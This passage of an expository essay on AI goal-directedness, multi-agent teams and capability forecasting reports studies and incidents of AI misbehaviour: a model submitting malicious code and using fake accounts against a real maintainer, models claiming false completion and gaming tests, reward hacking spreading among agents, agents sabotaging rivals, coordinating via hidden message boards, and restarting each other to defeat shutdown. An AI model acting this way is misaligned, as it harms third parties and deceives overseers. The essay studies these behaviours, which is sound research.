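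In a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff, the score dropped as the agent's moves became more random. It also dropped when the researchers enlarged the target, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

To deal with Shah's twitching robot, the measure lets researchers exclude a system's own actions from the goals it might have. Without this exclusion, the robot would get the highest possible score, because its goal could be the twitches themselves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model against the text it writes would provide little information for the same reason.

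How goal-directed a system seems depends heavily on which results researchers measure. A driverless taxi that visits ten unrelated addresses in a day seems aimless if they record only the addresses, but strongly goal-directed if they also record what each passenger asked for. A system could also pursue a goal that nobody thought to measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in how goal-directedness is defined, and argues that it can't be measured objectively at all. This seems too pessimistic for practical purposes, because researchers can still compare two versions of an agent on the same target, as long as they don't treat a low score as proof that the agent has no goals.

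A weak agent may also score badly because it lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability, so they asked how fully a model uses the abilities it is known to have:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error. The team first tested how well the model could measure in a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. For example, if random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.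 A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height. In some versions, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work. The team tested eight models in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements, although they could estimate heights quite well when that was their only task. The best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to a full score. Each model's score was fairly similar across tasks, and prompts urging it to try harder helped only a little.

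One possible objection is that combining several jobs is itself an ability. Someone who can juggle and can ride a unicycle may drop the balls when doing both, even while trying just as hard to juggle. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from missing ability rather than lack of effort, and that part would tend to shrink as models improved at long tasks.

The researchers supplied the goal, as in the world-model theorem, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had goals of its own. A schemer could also score well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason to study a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

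### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

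During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the moment before the attack in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from it. The investigators edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model carry on or paused it to ask about the situation.

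With about four of the 16 edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. Its behaviour changed much only when the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

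The capacities picture can naturally explain this gap. On this view, the model can recognise that the maintainer is real and judge that an attack would be wrong, but this judgement has little influence on how it chooses its next step in a hacking task. Similarly, a company can make a deal its lawyers would call illegal if the sales team never asks them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't check this without knowing more about the training.

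Prompting the model to think about harm during the task might help, but it would not be enough, because between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, already contained some reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Someone who favours the coherent-optimiser picture could reply that there is no gap to explain. A burglar can describe the harm that burglary does and still commit it. If Mythos 5's goal was to get the data and it gave no weight to the maintainer's interests, learning that the maintainer was real would change how it described the attack but give it no reason to stop. This explanation fits the result that 16 edits made no difference.

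The model's bad arguments also favoured the attack. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use them too. All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the investigators identified in models' answers about the maintainer supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should sometimes have led to the opposite mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning, and warn that it could mislead a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning to detect bad behaviour.

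However, an agent that cared only about the data would not have needed to persuade itself that its victim was fictional. It should also have treated the instruction not to attack as another obstacle, yet in 22 of 25 runs it didn't attack. We would be revising the goal to fit the result if we now said that the agent wanted a good score and expected to lose marks for disobeying.

The simplest reading seems to be that Mythos 5 was strongly goal-directed, that its goal came from the task, and that a direct prohibition restrained it much better than knowing who would get hurt. The case also weakens any inference from *Utility Engineering* about how models act, because nearly all of that paper's evidence consists of answers to questions, and Mythos 5's answers about harm were a poor guide to its actions.

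Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in one supplier's hacking tests, where the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the kind of task. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model pursuing the same sort of goal by other means.

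Results for newer models are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replayed scenario, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this is partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

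### Looking successful

Less dramatic misbehaviour is much more common, and may be better evidence of what drives current models. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in 2026, mostly on tasks that were very hard or difficult to check. The models often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, and presented weak results as strong ones. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

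In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous jobs. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it hadn't.

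Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking. Across many kinds of work, the models act as though they are trying to look successful. But he doesn't think they have a coherent misaligned goal or are sabotaging the work on purpose. He suspects much, perhaps most, of the behaviour comes from "a kludge of motivations" that earned high scores in training. One such motivation could be to skip the part of a task most likely to go visibly wrong, and another could be to write a long list of achievements.

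The models' admissions support this view. A model that leaves a serious flaw out of its report but points it out as soon as someone asks about problems is making little effort to hide it. As with Mythos 5, the way it acts when doing a task doesn't match the answer it gives when asked to judge.

The models' responses to Greenblatt's attempted fixes are harder to explain as a set of separate habits. He gave them a checklist to complete before finishing, and they skipped steps. He required them to state that they had completed it, and they sometimes said so falsely. When reviewers pointed out missing work, the models cited time limits that didn't exist or said the work was for later. Getting round one barrier after another looks like goal-directedness. But training might have rewarded each of these behaviours separately, and a model that had learned enough of them would seem inventive.

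Greenblatt is one researcher describing his own experience and what other users told him. He says that he uses the models in unusual ways and can't always tell a bad motive from a lack of ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the specific problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar behaviour to persist in work where even experts disagree about what counts as a good result.

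### What would count as a stable goal

Suppose a company suspects that its purchasing agent has a goal of helping one supplier, Acme, although nothing in its instructions favours Acme. The company could start by rewording the instructions, translating them, and adding an option to express no preference. If the agent then stops favouring Acme, the apparent preference came from the format of the question, as GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities may have.

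If the preference persists, the next step is to change the task. An agent that favours Acme when it orders paper, but not when it drafts a budget or handles complaints about late deliveries, probably has a narrow habit. An agent with the goal of helping Acme should do so in whatever way each task allows.

Finally, the company could remove Acme from its list of approved suppliers. As with the travel planner and its favourite airline, an agent with a simple bias would then stop favouring Acme, but one with an ulterior motive would find new ways to help Acme. If the agent did this under many different prompts and in unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence that it had a stable goal of its own.

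Mythos 5 was persistent in one respect, because it still attacked across 16 changes to what it knew. But the target came from its instructions, and a prohibition usually stopped it. To test whether it had goals beyond the task, researchers could give it the data and see whether it continued, or give it unrelated work and look for attempts to reach the same goal.

The behaviour Greenblatt describes recurs across tasks and often gets round obstacles, so it comes closer to a goal of the models' own. But it tends to stop when a user asks directly whether the work is finished. An agent whose only aim was to appear successful would have good reason to keep pretending then, unless it expected the user to catch the lie.

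## What is the agent when many AI systems work together?

Suppose the company with the suspicious purchasing agent tests the language model behind it and finds that the model has no preference for Acme. The agent might still favour Acme because of something outside the model, such as an old "Acme first" note in the agent's memory that the scaffolding adds to every request. The model would retain nothing between requests, but it would receive the note each time, so the agent would keep looking for ways to help Acme for as long as the note existed.

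Whether this agent has a lasting goal depends on what we count as part of it. The model alone has no lasting goal, but the model, memory and scaffolding together do. We can locate the goal by replacing or removing parts. If the company installs a different model and the agent still favours Acme, the goal wasn't in the old model. If the agent stops favouring Acme when someone deletes the note, the goal came from the note.

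The best boundary also depends on the question. Studying the model may be enough to predict how well the agent will word an email, but a forecaster who wants to predict which supplier it will favour next month has to include the memory, and perhaps the employee who edits it.

### A news feed that steers its readers

In the purchasing agent, the goal is at least written down somewhere. A system can also steer towards a result that none of its parts describes. Imagine a news site with one front page for all readers, run by five programs:

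1. A predictor estimates how likely readers are to click on each story.
2. A sorter puts the stories with the highest estimates at the top.
3. A log records the clicks.
4. A training program adjusts the predictor every night to fit the log.
5. A testing program tries several versions of the page every month and keeps the one with the highest click rate.

Say the site has 80 casual readers and 20 partisans. Casual readers click on 30% of calm stories and 20% of angry ones, while partisans click on 10% and 90%. Overall, the click rate is 34% for angry stories and 26% for calm ones, so the sorter puts angry stories first. If half the casual readers then leave in disgust, the rate rises to 43% for angry stories and falls to 23% for calm ones. Judged by click rate, the page now seems to work better, although each angry story gets 26 clicks instead of 34.

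*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes this effect, in which a recommender appears to improve because its audience has changed. It also describes a second route, in which the content changes existing readers' interests. For instance, people tend to find a false story more believable after seeing it.

With only the first four programs, the site would drift towards a partisan readership. With the fifth, the testing program, it steers towards one, because it can get round obstacles. Suppose the owners ban angry headlines. If one of next month's versions leads with alarming health stories, and these drive casual readers away as angry headlines did, that version may have the highest click rate, and the testing program will keep it. The site would then have got round the ban, even though the predictor only forecasts clicks and the testing program only compares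 click rates. Bengio's design for a safe predictor rules out this kind of selection.

We could predict the site's direction quite well by treating the whole site as one coherent optimiser that wants a high click rate. But this would be a poor way to predict whether the site would resist being switched off, because none of its programs models the site's power supply.

### When nobody checks the whole

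Teams of language-model agents raise the same problem, because developers mostly test models one at a time. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and software firm. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethical standards, partly because agents working on a narrow part of a problem tended not to apply the ethical limits on the whole problem.

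*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each would average $1,080 across all 100. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

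With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's gap on one task was a poor guide to its gap on the other.

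The researchers had another model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. Each coder on a team kept to its own module, as a manager would usually want, and no agent was responsible for the result. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who leave an emergency to one another.

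This analysis is limited because the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, and because in the recommender task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The tests of remedies are stronger evidence, because they changed the teams directly. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to edit any file, helped with most models. The most reliable remedy combined this with a safety document written by the manager. Peer review and group chats often made little difference. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might respond differently.

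If all nine agents had shared a stable goal of protecting patients, it wouldn't have mattered to them whose module was at fault. Their concern for patients seems to have depended on the role they were given. This favours the capacities picture, in which dividing a task among agents can also divide the goal, and there may be part of the goal that no agent pursues.

People can exploit this. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. It also cites a result that a group of agents may not accept correction even if each member does so on its own. For example, two agents could each pass a shutdown test alone because they stop whenever someone tells them to, but restart each other whenever one finds the other stopped.

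### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that served different people competing for the same resource. In one of their four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent submit jobs against a shared overnight computing budget that was too small for all of them. In a comparison condition, a single agent handled everyone's requests.

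With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't, and many did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some of the other companies' models instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, several times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a run can score well even when individual users are treated badly.

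The single agent had the advantage of seeing every request, but missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In another environment, agents had to get urgent patients into a fully booked clinic, and the relevant facts were sometimes spread over several calls. In those cases, for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5's teams failed to book in time, at least one agent eventually had every fact about the urgency.

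Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The evidence they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but other models' groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A group doesn't necessarily have the situational awareness that its members' combined knowledge would allow, so a forecaster who assumed it did would overestimate most of these groups.

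Separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent, but somebody has to find out what is going wrong, because the remedies in *Worse Together* depended on the cause. A team lead helped with the computing budget. But when agents were placing a group food order or making a booking, allowing only a lead to confirm was about as effective as rerunning the task. Making the agent read its messages before it could confirm rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent without those instructions.

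These results fit poorly with modelling the whole team as one optimiser, since the team wasted most of a budget that every user needed. They also fit poorly with modelling each agent as a determined optimiser for its own user. Such agents would have competed for the budget, but many of the Claude agents never submitted a job.

### How cheating spreads

Groups can also go wrong because their members become more alike. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions of each fixed in advance. Agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Their instructions told them not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

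When working alone, 7% of agents using the model GPT-5.6-luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The first cheats came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from being in a team. The sentence said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions of team agents whose record was still empty, only 4 of 68 did.

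An accepted cheat signals that cheating is allowed and gives an example of code that works. Vaid separated these two effects by changing the label. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered. The example mattered too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

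Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Reward-seeking could explain part of this, since an "accepted" label shows an agent what the grader rewards. It explains less well why agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Either way, the 7% figure from agents working alone predicted very poorly what the same model would do in a team. Cheating doesn't always spread, though. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model, so which models copy cheats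 most may depend on the setting.

### What copies have in common

Agents that run on the same model often act alike without communicating. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents competing for space in a job queue all flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

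Suppose each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of making a certain bad decision. If their errors are independent, an average of one agent will make it. If they are copies in the same situation, there may be a 99% chance that none of them makes it and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is the same, but another agent is likely to catch the mistake only in the first case.

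Some variety in agents' choices can help a group finish its work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes a 2026 experiment in which groups of nine agents could finish all eight of their jobs only if at least six agents chose option A and at least two chose option B. Giving each agent a different random number, instead of one number for the whole group, barely changed how many chose A overall. But it mixed the choices within groups, which let nine of the 24 groups finish every job.

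Copies of a model can act alike without sharing a goal. Anthropic also gave three copies of one model access to the same software project and told each to convert it to a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. The copies fought in similar ways because they had the same weights, but their different instructions gave them conflicting goals. Anyone who argues that copies of an AI will cooperate against people therefore has to show that the copies' goals come from something they share.

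### Could a group become a single agent?

In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson reports that they used file names in a compromised software store as a hidden message board, shared methods of attack there, and began calling themselves a swarm. Some reasoned that they should continue because others were. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

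This group found a way round an obstacle, as a single goal-directed agent would. But it pursued only the modest goal of getting the answers to its test. The agents were also unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have strengthened a tendency they already had.

Shared training could make such coordination easier. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would start training agents to coordinate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another in the Hugging Face attack.

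Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that motives could also become more unified after deployment. At first, each instance may care only about its own current reward, which gives it little reason to help the others. One instance might then acquire an ambitious long-term goal by chance, because someone gives it a very large task, or because it realises that nobody is rewarding it any more and starts to reflect on what it wants. It would have reason to recruit others through memory files, chat channels or shared code. Instances that only want a high score today have no reason to spread that wish, so the ambitious goal could become dominant over time.

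How far an ambitious goal spreads among AI instances depends, as with an infection, on how many others each instance with the goal recruits. If the average is one half, a single ambitious instance leads to about two in total, including itself. If the average stays above one, the goal can spread until there are no more instances to reach.

Vaid's results suggest that this number may currently be low, at least for cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Cheating spread easily while agents could see it, but the effect mostly disappeared when the agent or task changed. Better memory, or training that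 continues during deployment, could make the effect last longer.

Anderson gives two further reasons to expect ambitious groups. Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help, and monitoring that removes the most obvious groups will leave the persistent and secretive ones. Both are plausible, but the Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for them, and Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative. Redwood proposes a useful test, in which a team of testers controls a small, random share of an AI's actions and tries to cause a failure elsewhere. If the testers often succeeded, a forecast based on instances' first-day motives would soon be out of date. A group that fits the capacities picture well in its first week might fit the coherent-optimiser picture better a year later.

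### A market with safety rules

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for making large networks of agents safe. The Google DeepMind team thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a patchwork of agents with different skills. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth assign the work and write the report. Specialised agents are often cheaper than one that does everything. The idea draws heavily on Drexler's services, but Tomašev and colleagues worry that a network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing.

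DeepMind researchers propose that agents do business inside a controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) had already classified such markets by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the outside world. The DeepMind researchers favour a designed market with guarded connections. Their plan has four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance.

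Suppose a hospital uses this market to buy a sepsis program. Every agent that works on the program has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. The agent that takes the contract deposits a bond, and a separate AI judge tests the program before the hospital pays. If the judge finds the agent negligent, the hospital receives the bond. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading if activity surges, and monitors look for clusters of agents that have started to work as a permanent unit. The bond would give one agent a reason to check the whole program, much like the safety lead in *Aligning AI Teams*, but only if the contract covered the finished program, not just a module.

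The plan assumes that its layers will mostly fail independently, which is doubtful if the agents, the judge and the monitors all run on similar models, because copies behave so alike. It also relies on prices and competition to discipline agents. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents told to maximise their own profits matched one another's prices to the penny, even when they could not communicate privately. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate such collusion and want monitors to look for it, but it is hard to penalise agents that have only read a public price list.

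The case for a patchwork has also weakened. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that took a person three hours. Single agents can now handle much longer ones, so general ability might appear in one system first. The plan could still be useful even then, because such systems would also trade and work with one another.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other problems. The market is only valuable if agents can affect the outside world, but every connection to that world is a possible escape route. Human reviewers may not be able to keep up with the number of decisions. Safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate. Somebody also has to run the register of identities and the emergency stops, and a company or a group of agents that took control of them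 could use the safeguards against everyone else.

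## Which picture suits which forecast?

Anyone deciding whether to set up a market like DeepMind's has to forecast, for systems nobody has built yet, when an AI will first be able to do serious damage, how often ordinary systems will cause accidents, whether a future system would accept correction, and whether AI could take power from people. The capacities picture does better on the first two questions, where forecasters can measure separate abilities and count failures. The coherent-optimiser picture becomes more useful as a forecast gets further from what testers have observed. On the last question, each picture covers a danger the other tends to miss.

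### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and record how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and the researchers fit a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

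Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For example, if an agent has a two-hour horizon and β is 1, we should expect it to finish 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues for a year, the horizon will be:

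27 hours × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

That is nearly seven working weeks. This estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, 27 hours would grow to only 89. A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

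Errors in the horizon itself matter less than they might seem to. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But at the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

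### What the hours leave out

A horizon of 270 hours wouldn't mean that an AI could work alone for 270 hours, or replace an employee for seven weeks. The hours measure how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also points out that:

- most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity;
- the human testers know little about each project beforehand, so an experienced employee might be much faster;
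- an automatic check can score the tasks, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade;
- a 50% success rate doesn't mean that every task is a coin toss.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A second attempt would have helped only with the remaining tasks.

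Most of the human times for the November tasks are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), which adds another uncertainty. Doublings in task length may also not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which gives some support to extrapolating the recent trend. But METR's earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we can't know from those data whether the pattern holds up to 270 hours.

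AI capabilities outside software may be years behind even if they are improving equally fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several factors of ten. An area where the horizon is a thousand times shorter than in software is ten doublings behind, or three years at the current pace.

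The gap is large for messy work within software companies too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would be 18 months behind if it followed the same trend. Naam thinks it is improving more slowly, because the gap has grown since June. However, the comparison relies on converting other benchmark scores into time horizons and includes little or no data from Anthropic. Some of the workplace tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

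None of these measurements concerns what an agent is trying to achieve. A longer horizon shows that a system can sustain effort on a long task, which is one of the three senses of coherence, but the goal still comes from the task.

### Uneven abilities

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had already dropped one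 task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though they roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster relying on the index would have missed most of that difference.

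METR saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### A shared factor

A model's abilities are uneven but related. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering on Epoch's index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Both models are strong in both subjects, and their ranking changes between subjects only because their scores are so close.

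Researchers have used factor analysis, a method from intelligence testing, to measure how much benchmark scores have in common. David Ilić applied it in 2023 to more than 1,200 language models and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. In the same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted better: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

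These results arise partly from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the correlation mostly disappears. A factor that mainly reflects general progress is still relevant to forecasters, who care about growth over time, because it implies that a year of progress will probably improve most abilities.

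An AI agent's capacities may not all become good enough in the same year. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where an automatic check can grade the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Persuading a suspicious official or choosing a research direction is much harder to grade, so these abilities may improve more slowly.

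### Four abilities at once

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI could rob a bank online without human help. The AI would need to find a weakness in the bank's software, deceive the staff, hide the money and keep the operation going for weeks. The forecaster gives each ability a 50% chance of being present by the end of 2028.

If the four abilities are independent, the chance of having all of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If they always arrive together, it is 50%, eight times as high, even though the forecaster gives each ability the same probability in both cases.

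Real abilities are probably somewhere in between. Say there is a 50% chance of a general advance in AI by 2028, which would give each ability a 90% chance of being present, and that each has only a 10% chance without it. Each ability still has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all four is:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

So how closely the abilities are correlated matters more than a fairly large error in the estimate for any one of them. Raising every estimate from 50% to 60%, while still treating the abilities as independent, would raise the answer only from 6% to 13%. The answer seems to lie between 6% and 50%, because the evidence for a shared factor suggests that the abilities are correlated, and the uneven results on real work suggest that the correlation is imperfect.

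The capacities picture also allows for the four capacities to come from different sources. A criminal who could deceive the staff and hide the money would need an AI only for the other two, and the chance of an AI having both is 25% even if they are independent. AI-assisted robbery may therefore become possible years before an AI could carry out a robbery alone.

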